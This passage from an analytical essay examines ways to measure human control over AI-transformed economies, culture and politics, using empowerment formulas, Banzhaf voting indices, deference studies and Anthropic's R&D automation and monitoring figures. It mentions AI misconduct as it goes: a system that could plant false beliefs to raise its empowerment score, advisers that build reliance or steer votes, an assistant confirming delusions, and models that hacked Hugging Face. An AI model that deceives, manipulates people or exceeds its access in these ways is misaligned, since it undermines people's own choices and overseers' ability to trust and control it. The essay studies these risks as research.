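$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$$

To protect one person against gains to eight billion others, $\xi$ has to be about 33. But at that value, a single coma patient with no options would add 1 to the sum, more than the roughly 0.93 that eight billion people with 1 bit each would add together. Heitzig and Potham accept that such strong aversion to inequality may look extreme. They defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that each person should have the final say over at least a few matters.

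So far they have tested the 2025 version in one small simulation. In all five training runs, a robot in a grid of cells learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of a person's way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The grid had only one person in it, so the experiment did not test how the formula handles inequality.

The score also depends heavily on the list of goals. Suppose one person can with certainty reach 1,000 consumer goals and no political ones, and another 500 consumer goals and eight political ones. The first scores about 10.0 bits and the second about 9.0. On that list, the rich voters whose votes change nothing would outrank a poorer population that governed itself. An analyst could give political goals more weight, but the weights would then determine the result.

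Neither version of the formula includes the AI system's own power. Heitzig and Potham mention a robot that does research and shares all its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. The person gains power, but the robot gains more. The score would still go up, so a world could improve on this measure every year while humans became disempowered relative to AI.

### Why joint action has to count

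In the 2026 version, an explicit axiom makes the total depend only on each person's individual power. But groups whose members have the same individual options can differ in what they can do together. The landowners who drained their river because they had no way to agree on a limit would score the same as neighbours with an assembly, unless the assembly changed somebody's individual chances. Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote that one could score every group by the collective goals it could reach. This would take a lot of computation, since even 30 people can form more than a billion groups.

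Individual scores can also rise at other people's expense. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to increase one user's empowerment in a grid with movable boxes, and tracked a bystander who shared the space. In 27 to 96 per cent of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and the assistant's objective made a large difference. The simulated bystanders never changed their behaviour in response, as real people might. Even so, giving everyone an assistant of this kind would not necessarily increase their collective power.

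Voting theory offers a measure that accounts for joint action. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often each voter is decisive. Its inputs are the number of votes each voter holds and the number a proposal needs to pass. The analyst lists every group of voters that could pass a proposal, then counts, for each voter, the groups that could no longer pass it if that voter left. A voter's index is their count divided by the total for all voters.

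A member of a voting body can hold many votes and still have no power over the outcome. In 1964, the six members of the board that governed Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass a proposal. One of them together with all three other members had at most 56 votes, so the member with 21 votes could never change the result.

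Now suppose three humans hold one vote each, an AI bloc holds three, and a proposal needs four. The humans cannot pass anything without the bloc, but the bloc needs only one human to join it. Seven groups can win, each made up of the bloc and at least one human, and the bloc is decisive in all seven. Each human is decisive in only one group, when no other human joins the bloc. The AI therefore accounts for seven of the ten decisive cases, which gives it 70 per cent of the power and the humans together 30 per cent, although the votes are evenly split. The effective number of powers is 3.0 if calculated from the votes and 1.9 if calculated from the Banzhaf shares.

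If the humans vote as one bloc, a proposal passes only when both blocs support it, so power is split 50–50. The humans gain power entirely by acting together, since nobody has acquired a vote. The table extends the example by splitting the AI bloc into three systems with one vote each, which may or may not vote together.

| Humans' share of voting power | The three AI systems vote separately | The three AI systems vote as a bloc |
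|---|---|---|
| Humans vote separately | 50% | 30% |
| Humans vote as a bloc | 70% | 50% |

Copies of one AI model might easily vote alike, whereas people have to build parties, unions or assemblies to do so. A measure of individual rights alone would therefore miss a large shift in power, which is why collective human agency includes the ability to make joint decisions.

If the three humans vote as a bloc and settle their common position by majority, one of them may have to vote against their own view. They still gain influence on average. If everyone's opinion is like an independent coin toss, each human has a one-in-eight chance of changing the result when voting separately and a one-in-four chance inside the bloc.

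That coin-toss assumption is a weakness of the Banzhaf index, because real opinions cluster. The index also covers only the written rules, so it leaves out who puts proposals on the agenda and whether officials carry out the result. If one of the three humans always votes as the AI systems recommend, the AI bloc in effect has four votes and can pass any proposal, but an index calculated from the rules would still give the bloc 70 per cent of the voting power.

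### A single number from 0 to 1

Some writers use a number without a formula behind it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe effective human agency at time $t$ as

$$H_{\text{agency}}(t) \in [0, 1]$$

where 0 stands for no meaningful agency and 1 for strong human influence. They say that this gives a direction and not a calibrated scale, and they set no threshold below which people count as disempowered. They also leave unresolved how influence is distributed among people and which decisions remain open to challenge.

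Those gaps can change the score: the dictator's world could get 1 or close to 0, depending on whose control counts. How the analyst counts the decisions people can challenge matters just as much. Suppose a country makes ten kinds of public decision and its citizens can overturn six of them, which cover only 20 per cent of public spending. Its agency is 0.6 if every kind of decision counts equally and 0.2 if the analyst weights them by spending.

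Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the present level of agency, $H$, from the probability of avoiding its permanent loss, $Q_{\text{agency}}$. To take invented figures, a country under emergency rule might have an $H$ of 0.2 and a $Q_{\text{agency}}$ of 0.95, because everyone expects the old constitution to return within a year. A comfortable society whose people were forgetting how to run its ministries might have an $H$ of 0.7 and a $Q_{\text{agency}}$ of 0.4. Ranking the two by $H$ alone would put the second country first, which is the wrong order for someone worried about the long term.

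### Combining the economy, culture and the state

Suppose an analyst has somehow scored human control in each domain for two countries. Country A scores 0.9 for the economy, 0.8 for the state and 0.1 for culture, while country B scores 0.5 in all three.

| Rule | Country A (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | Country B (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.42 | 0.50 | B |
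| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 | B |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores. The rules give different results because they differ in how far they let a gain in one domain make up for a loss in another. With the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in the economy cancels a loss of 0.1 in culture. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so halving the culture score lowers the result as much as halving the economy score, and a zero in any domain makes the whole score zero. With the minimum, the overall score equals the lowest domain score, so gains in other domains cannot raise it.

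Governments and statisticians already face this choice. The United Nations Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, used an ordinary mean until 2010. It then switched to a geometric mean, partly so that a high score in one area would no longer fully offset a low score in another.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* separates comparisons of power that need no value judgement from those that do. One person is at least as powerful as another if the first can bring about every future that the second can. This rule settles some cases but leaves others open, such as a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor one who can go anywhere. Ranking those two requires a further input, such as a statement of what the person values. Similarly, a country with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 ranks at least as high as country A under any sensible rule, but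 ranking countries A and B requires a value judgement.

Some reasons for preferring one rule are predictions rather than value judgements. An analyst might choose the minimum after concluding that a loss of control over culture soon spreads to the state, but could instead account for this by forecasting next year's scores. The scores may also be hard to compare across domains. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that their own three descriptors of a civilisation (biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency) need not share a scale. The same may be true of the three domains, in which case nobody knows whether 0.5 in culture is as much control as 0.5 in the economy. Publishing the three scores side by side avoids having to choose a rule or assume a common scale, but it leaves some countries unranked.

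### When something else shapes the choice

Most of the formulas measure only the ability to reach goals, so they miss the power to shape what people want, a form of power Lukes described. They can give a high score to a population that has lost the collective capacity to set and reset its goals, which Chin and colleagues regard as control at the scale of humanity.

Empowerment depends on what would happen if people chose differently, not on how they actually choose. If voters could choose among four energy policies and an AI adviser persuaded all of them to pick the same one in every election, they would still have 2 bits of empowerment.

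Heitzig and Potham's measure covers all the goals on the list, so an AI system cannot raise the score by talking people into wanting what they already have. But the score also doesn't fall if the system talks them out of ever pursuing some goal, because it depends only on how they would fare if they did pursue it. False beliefs can even raise the score. If villagers would all be better off digging a well together but each expects the others to stay at home, a system could falsely tell each of them that the others have already agreed. The well then gets built, and everyone can reach more goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this incentive and suggest penalizing any gap between what people believe about one another and what the system predicts.

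*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* measures a nearby problem, in which a person's wants stay the same but their reliance on an adviser grows. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice at time $t$. In each round it changes to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1 - \delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, and $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades. This $\eta$ is unrelated to the exponent in Heitzig and Potham's formula. With invented values of $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.02$, someone who starts out fully independent follows the advice about 60 per cent of the time after ten rounds.

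The paper defines the person's power as what they can secure no matter what the adviser says. If a decision is worth 1 when they make it themselves and 0 under the worst possible advice, they can count on only $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. A kind adviser lowers this figure as much as a cruel one, because the measure covers what the adviser could do, whether or not it does. In one example, an adviser rewarded for the user's approval gains from building reliance in a session of sixteen rounds but not in one of fifteen. The model leaves out people who use the advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third road.

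An analyst can look for changes in what people want by measuring the adviser's influence as well as the voters'. Suppose voters choose between two policies, the government always carries out their choice, and each voter follows an AI system's recommendation 90 per cent of the time. The voters together have 1 bit of empowerment over the policy. The AI system has about 0.53 bits over each vote, the same as in the unreliable ministry example. An analyst who found high figures for both would then examine the advice.

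A high figure for the adviser does not prove manipulation, because good advice also changes votes. For example, voters might be deciding whether to repair a dam that has an even chance of being cracked. One adviser recommends repairs only when the dam is cracked, while another always recommends them because its owner sells concrete. Both could influence voters equally strongly. Each vote carries about 0.53 bits of information about the dam's condition with the honest adviser but none with the other, because people then vote the same way whether or not the dam is cracked.

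That comparison works because an engineer can inspect the dam, but nobody can check in the same way whether a good life should include paid work. If a generation taught by AI tutors came to think politics was a waste of time, an analyst might be able to estimate the tutors' influence, but would still need a standard for telling capture from progress.

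## Indicators for the economy, culture and politics

Nobody collects the data these formulas would need for a whole society, so an analyst judging where today's world stands on the control axis has to use cruder figures. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the labour share, AI's share of output, and the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems. For culture, they suggest the proportion of widely consumed content that people still create, and the prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI systems. Their political indicators include the complexity of laws, the part AI plays in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well ordinary democratic methods still change outcomes.

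They acknowledge that many of these systems have no external reference point to judge a reading against. The data are also limited. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns that the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact is struggling to keep up with the technology.

### Wages and the AI share of output

The labour share is the part of income that people receive for their work. In the United States it was around 60 per cent for over a century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 53.8 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Comparing the two numbers may exaggerate the fall, because the bureau's series covers only businesses outside farming, and statisticians disagree about how much of a self-employed person's income to count as wages.

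A lasting fall in wages as a share of all income would suggest that employers need people less, and people would lose the influence that comes from being needed. They would also receive a smaller share of income. For example, if a quarter of capital income reaches the population at large, a drop in wages from 60 to 54 per cent of all income cuts the population's share from 70 to about 66 per cent.

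The labour share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Most of the decline in the bureau's series came in the 2000s, and economists have blamed import competition and the growing market power of large firms, among other things. The labour share can also stay high while most people lose influence, because it counts a star AI researcher's salary as wages, like a nurse's.

Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to report AI's share of output separately from both labour and capital. No national statistics office does this yet, and the figure would depend heavily on how it was measured. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 for a contract that an AI system drafts almost entirely for $1 and a lawyer checks for $100. AI's share is close to 100 per cent of the words, about 1 per cent of the cost of the work, and 0.1 per cent of the price.

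Software provides some partial figures. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming tool, makes 2.6 million commits (saved sets of changes) a week on the code-hosting site GitHub, or 4.5 per cent of all public commits there. The 2.6 million is less than 1 per cent of the 275 million commits that GitHub processes each week, but it excludes Claude Code's commits to private projects.

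The share is much higher inside Anthropic. The company says in *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 report behind that headline, that Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code added to its own software. But a large share of the code need not be a large share of the value. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that even a 90 per cent share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code of little value. A reader went further in a comment on the blog, calling the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

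How much of this code people check may matter more for human control. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. A company in that position can hire more reviewers, accept the delay, or let AI do the reviewing. The share of AI-written changes that a person understands before they take effect would be a useful indicator, though reviewers who approve changes without reading them would inflate it.

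### Who decides at work

No published series tracks the major corporate decisions that AI systems make, or the money they spend without supervision. The closest regular data come from Anthropic, which sorts conversations with Claude into augmentation, where a person and the system work on a task together, and automation, where the system does the task directly. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported 57 per cent augmentation and 43 per cent automation in the first edition of Anthropic's index. For November 2025, Anthropic reported 52 per cent augmentation and 45 per cent automation among users of its chat service. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* says that nearly eight in ten interactions were automated when companies connected Claude directly to their own software.

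A rising automated share means that people take part in fewer of the steps, but not necessarily that they have lost control of the result. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helpful augmentation and harmful displacement as an open research question. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios that the distinction between delegating a task fully and going back and forth on it was subtle. The share also gives every interaction the same weight. A shop that has Claude translate 10,000 product descriptions adds 10,000 automated interactions, while a board that lets Claude choose a merger partner might add one.

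Separating decisions about what to do from decisions about how to do it gives a better measure of control. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people typically make most of the planning decisions and Claude makes most of the execution decisions. Similarly, a passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination but not the route. If planning decisions also moved to Claude, that would be a bigger change than any further rise in automated execution. Even this measure could overstate human control, because an employee who plans her own work may be carrying out a strategy that an AI system proposed to her manager.

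*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University, 2025) proposed a Human Agency Scale for individual work tasks. The scale has five levels, from H1 (least human involvement) to H5 (most).

| Level | Who does the task |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI system handles it alone |
| H2 | The AI system needs a little human input at a few key points |
| H3 | Human and AI system work as equal partners |
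| H4 | The AI system needs substantial human input to succeed |
| H5 | The task depends on continuous human involvement |

The researchers asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations what level of human involvement they wanted in tasks they do, and asked AI experts what level the technology would require. The answers covered 844 tasks. In 47 of the occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. On nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

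That gap may be an early warning. Where workers want H3 and the technology needs only H1, people stay involved because of custom, law or an employer's choice, and competition could end their involvement. If experts in a later survey rated many tasks closer to H1, more jobs would be in that position. But the survey, from early 2025, recorded wishes and judgements about feasibility, not what employers had done, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. Agency over a task is also different from agency over an organisation. A clerk may have to do every step of a job herself (H5) under orders she has no say in, while the members of a cooperative could leave all their bookkeeping to AI (H1) and still vote on everything the cooperative does.

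### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

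Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model might give AI agents too much credit because they document everything they do, or too little because researchers discuss the agents' best ideas in meetings that leave no record.

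Small rating errors would matter, because the headline figure depends on the boundary between two neighbouring levels. Suppose exactly 90 per cent of the work is at AL3 or AL4, and the raters rate one in ten pieces of AL3 work as AL4 but make no other mistakes. The true share of AI-led work would then be about 19 per cent, not 26. That would still be a large rise in six months, provided the raters were not much stricter in February. Human raters, ideally people who don't work for Anthropic, could check a random sample.

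If the index keeps rising, fewer people will be able to slow or refuse the work of building more capable AI. But AI can lead a task that humans chose and can cancel, so the 26 per cent figure does not measure how much control Anthropic's staff have lost. The company's figures on supervision may be more informative. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week reached a human.

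Machines do nearly all the routine supervision. A low number of human reviews could be reassuring or alarming, depending on whether the monitors catch what matters, and the number alone doesn't show whether they do. Outsiders could learn more by planting known violations among the transcripts and counting how many reach a person.

One company's research department is also a poor sample of the economy, because its staff know AI unusually well and software is among the easiest kinds of work to automate. The figures are public only because Anthropic decided to release them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes public evidence on automated AI research as depending almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

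### The share of culture that machines make

Estimates of how much web content is AI-made vary widely depending on what counts as AI-made. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran a detector over 65,000 English-language web articles published between January 2020 and May 2025 and classified about half of the newest ones as AI-generated. Ahrefs, another marketing firm, examined 900,000 web pages that first appeared in April 2025. It found some AI text in 74 per cent of them, but only 2.5 per cent seemed to be entirely AI-written.

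Kulveit and colleagues specify widely consumed content, which gives a different result from counting all the content produced. Graphite found that people wrote 86 per cent of the articles in Google's search results. In late 2025, the music service Deezer reported that about a third of the tracks it received each day were fully AI-generated, but accounted for only about 0.5 per cent of listening. Songs that nobody plays have little effect on a culture, so the share of people's attention is a better indicator than the share of output.

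If AI's share of attention rose from 0.5 to 50 per cent, many human artists would lose their audience, and culture would depend less on what people felt moved to make. But the figure doesn't measure who had the idea. A playwright who dictates every scene to an AI system may have more control over the result than a copywriter who follows a template without AI. AI detectors also make mistakes, and they become less reliable as AI writing resembles human writing more closely and people pick up habits from AI.

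Selection matters as much as production. YouTube's product chief said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70 per cent of viewing time on the site. Humans had made almost all of those videos, so a count of AI-made content would have been close to zero even though software was selecting most of what people watched. An analyst would need to track the share of content made by AI, the share of viewing selected by software, and how easily viewers can change the rules of selection.

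### Deference in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* studies whether people let AI systems think for them, which figures on content don't show. It uses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and the other two helped write the gradual disempowerment paper. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

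The ratings cover three ways a conversation could leave someone less able to live by their own values. Because the researchers could rarely observe those values, they mainly measured the potential for harm. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written.

| Category | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
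|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The rates also varied by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential in some category, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use.

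The researchers separately recorded four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 involved severe vulnerability. Rates of potential and actual harm mostly rose with the severity of each condition.

The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over this period, especially after May 2025. People may have started deferring more or become more willing to discuss private troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than average. Training models on such ratings could therefore encourage the behaviour, although in a separate test a standard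 model of user preferences neither increased nor reduced it much.

The classifier's severity rating was within one step of a human's in more than 95 per cent of test cases, which is good enough to identify broad patterns but not to detect small year-to-year changes. All the conversations came from one company's service. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they would miss someone who regretted a decision a month later and never told Claude.

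Even a perfect version of these figures would not measure a collective loss of control. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes deference from disempowerment, since a patient who follows a good doctor's advice may be acting entirely on her own values. It also describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural, because people excluded from the economy or the state have fewer options, however clearly they think.

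The effect of deference to AI on a society depends on whether people defer in the same direction. Suppose a referendum would pass by 52 per cent to 48 without AI advice, and voters on both sides are equally likely to follow AI advisers. If 40 per cent of voters follow advisers whose recommendations split evenly, the referendum still passes with about 51 per cent. If only 4 per cent follow advisers, but all of those advisers recommend a no vote, support drops to 49.9 per cent and the referendum fails. An indicator of collective influence would need to measure how similar the advice is and how many people receive it on the same question.

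*Who's in Charge?* suggests one way for individual harm to become collective. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of humans and AI may outcompete people who work alone. If the human members of those teams routinely approve work that doesn't reflect their values, more and more economic and cultural output will fail to reflect human values, even though a person approves all of it.

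### Whether policy follows the public

For politics, the most direct indicator is how often governments do what most people want. Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), compared survey answers by income group with what the government did within four years. People at the middle of the income distribution represented average citizens, and people at the ninetieth percentile represented economic elites. Changes happened about 30 per cent of the time when a narrow majority of the public favoured them, and about 43 per cent of the time when 80 per cent did.

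Gilens and Page then estimated each group's influence while holding the other groups' preferences constant. Average citizens had almost no influence. The chance of a policy change was about 18 per cent when one in five members of the economic elite supported it, and about 45 per cent when four in five did.

Critics dispute this estimate more than the raw counts. The preferences of the two income groups correlate at 0.78, which makes their effects hard to separate. Omar Bashir ran simulations in 2015 and concluded that the statistical test tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens by a wide margin. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in 2017 that majorities of the middle and the rich disagreed on only about a tenth of the questions, and that the rich got their way on 53 per cent of those, only slightly more often than the middle. These win rates do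 not measure how much influence either group had, because people can get a policy they like without having influenced it.

The data end in 2002, so they are only a baseline from before modern AI. A much weaker link between public opinion and policy in a repeat study would be a bad sign. A stronger link would be a good sign only if people had formed their opinions without much steering, since a government whose AI systems persuaded voters to like its plans would also appear responsive. The method also misses any issue that surveys didn't ask about.

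Democracy indices cover far more countries and appear every year. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg combines thousands of experts' judgements on matters such as elections, courts and civil liberties. Its 2025 report classified 88 countries as democracies and 91 as autocracies at the end of 2024, with 72 per cent of the world's population in the autocracies. By that measure, most people already had little control over their governments, for reasons unrelated to AI.

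A falling score would usually mean that leaders had become harder to remove or criticise. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that some of the recent decline may reflect experts becoming more pessimistic, because objective measures such as how often incumbents lose elections had changed little. The opposite error, a score that stays high while human control declines, matters more for gradual disempowerment. The Hollow League could keep a nearly perfect score because its elections are still free. Researchers would have to ask the experts a new question, such as whether the last change of government altered what the ministries' AI systems did.

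The other political indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose are harder to interpret. They suggest the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. But the American Code of Federal Regulations passed 180,000 pages in about 2016, before AI systems could draft a usable regulation, and in future AI might make laws shorter or explain them better. Counting official roles for AI could be equally misleading. In 2025 Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister, with responsibility for public procurement. A count would include Diella whether or not officials can overrule it, and would miss an AI system that drafts a minister's every decision but has no title.

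Kulveit and colleagues also want indicators of how power moves between the systems, for instance through lobbying. In 2025, technology investors and executives committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. A rise in such spending would suggest that money from AI was becoming more important in politics. But the total doesn't show who won, or whether voters would have chosen differently without it.

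### A counterfactual test

For all three systems, the composite scheme adds a test of whether a change would happen if most people wanted it, and whether they could undo it later. The first part follows Dahl's definition of power, and the second reflects the requirement that people can revise their decisions.

Let $p_1$ be the probability that the change happens by a given date if most people want it, and $p_0$ the probability if most people don't. Public influence over the change is then

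$$I = p_1 - p_0$$

Let $r$ be the probability that people could reverse the change within a given time if they later changed their minds. Suppose voters are deciding whether to raise a tax and whether to hand the power grid to AI operators. In both cases $p_1$ is 0.8 and $p_0$ is 0.1, so their influence today, $I$, is 0.7. But if $r$ is 0.9 for the tax and 0.05 for the grid, only the tax decision leaves them with much control afterwards. As with the scores for the economy, culture and the state, reporting $I$ and $r$ separately avoids choosing a rule for combining them.

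Nobody can observe both what happens when most people want something and what would have happened if they hadn't. An analyst can instead look at similar past decisions, including referendums that went each way, and list everyone who could block the change and what the public could do about each of them. A rehearsal is better evidence of reversibility than a legal right. If a ministry switched off its AI systems for a week and its staff could still pay pensions, that would justify a higher estimate of $r$.

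The choice of changes can distort the result. For example, voters may have great influence over the date of a public holiday but none over who owns the data centres. Analysts should therefore choose a varied set of changes before they know the answers, and include some that powerful people oppose.

The test doesn't require that most people want the change or would be wise to want it. It also isn't enough for the change to happen, because a company might slow down for its own reasons while the public has no influence over it.

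### Applying the test to the 2026 calls for a slowdown

The 2026 calls to slow the most advanced AI development are a useful example because the proposed change was large and powerful people disagreed about it. The Next Web reports that in June Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause such development, and did not think a pause by one laboratory would be enough. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for government regulation and a broader slowdown.

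Other powerful people responded within days. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia argued that AI companies would pace development safely on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that laboratories should rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

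In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. That is a much weaker demand than a pause, and people may care more about prices or health care when they vote. The test nevertheless assumes that a clear majority in every major country wants a slowdown and cares a great deal about it. Their options would depend on who had to slow down.

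| Who would slow down | Who can decide this | What the public could do |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Its executives and board | Boycott it, refuse to work for it, or press legislators to act |
| All American developers | Congress and the president | Elect people who support a slowdown |
| All leading developers worldwide | Several governments, including those of the United States and China | Press their own government to negotiate, where they are free to |

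A single company can stop quickly if its leaders want to. Ghaffary notes that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That shows a pause is technically possible, but OpenAI's managers made the decision. Customers and staff have some influence over such managers, but the general public has little.

American voters could act through Congress, which can override a president's veto with a two-thirds majority in each house. Without that majority, and with the president still opposed, they would have to wait for his successor to take office in January 2029, 28 months after Amodei's essay. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In an analysis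 published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if that pace rose no further, developers would make as much progress in 28 months as they used to make in 56.

The estimate is very uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted much of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. Most of the period the figures cover came before Amodei's essay, so they don't show that his call had failed. They do show that even a slowdown that a chief executive supports would have to overcome strong momentum inside his own company.

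A worldwide slowdown would be harder to achieve than an American one. Each government would want to know that the others were complying, which is why Anthropic asked for a mechanism that could be verified. Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, so a majority there would have less influence over whether it joined. In 2026, public influence looks low for a worldwide slowdown within a year or two, and moderate for an American one over several years, because elections could still change who makes the decision. These are rough judgements, and a serious accident might quickly increase public influence in both cases.

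A slowdown does better than continuing at full speed on the second half of the test. If people regretted a pause, companies could restart training on the same computers, although this would not help patients who had died waiting for an AI-designed drug. If people regretted not pausing, they could still shut down systems that a few companies ran, but they couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded, and shutting down systems that hospitals and banks relied on would be very disruptive. A long enough slowdown could itself become hard to reverse if it gave an agency the power to inspect every data centre and nobody could abolish that agency.

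The main obstacles in 2026 were a president who opposed new rules, companies that did not want to fall behind, and governments that did not trust one another. Because these obstacles were human, the composite scheme would attribute the low score to too few people sharing control rather than to AI systems having taken it. The test could give the same score in 2036 for a different reason if the president and the companies all wanted to stop but could no longer run their ministries and factories without the AI systems they were trying to switch off.
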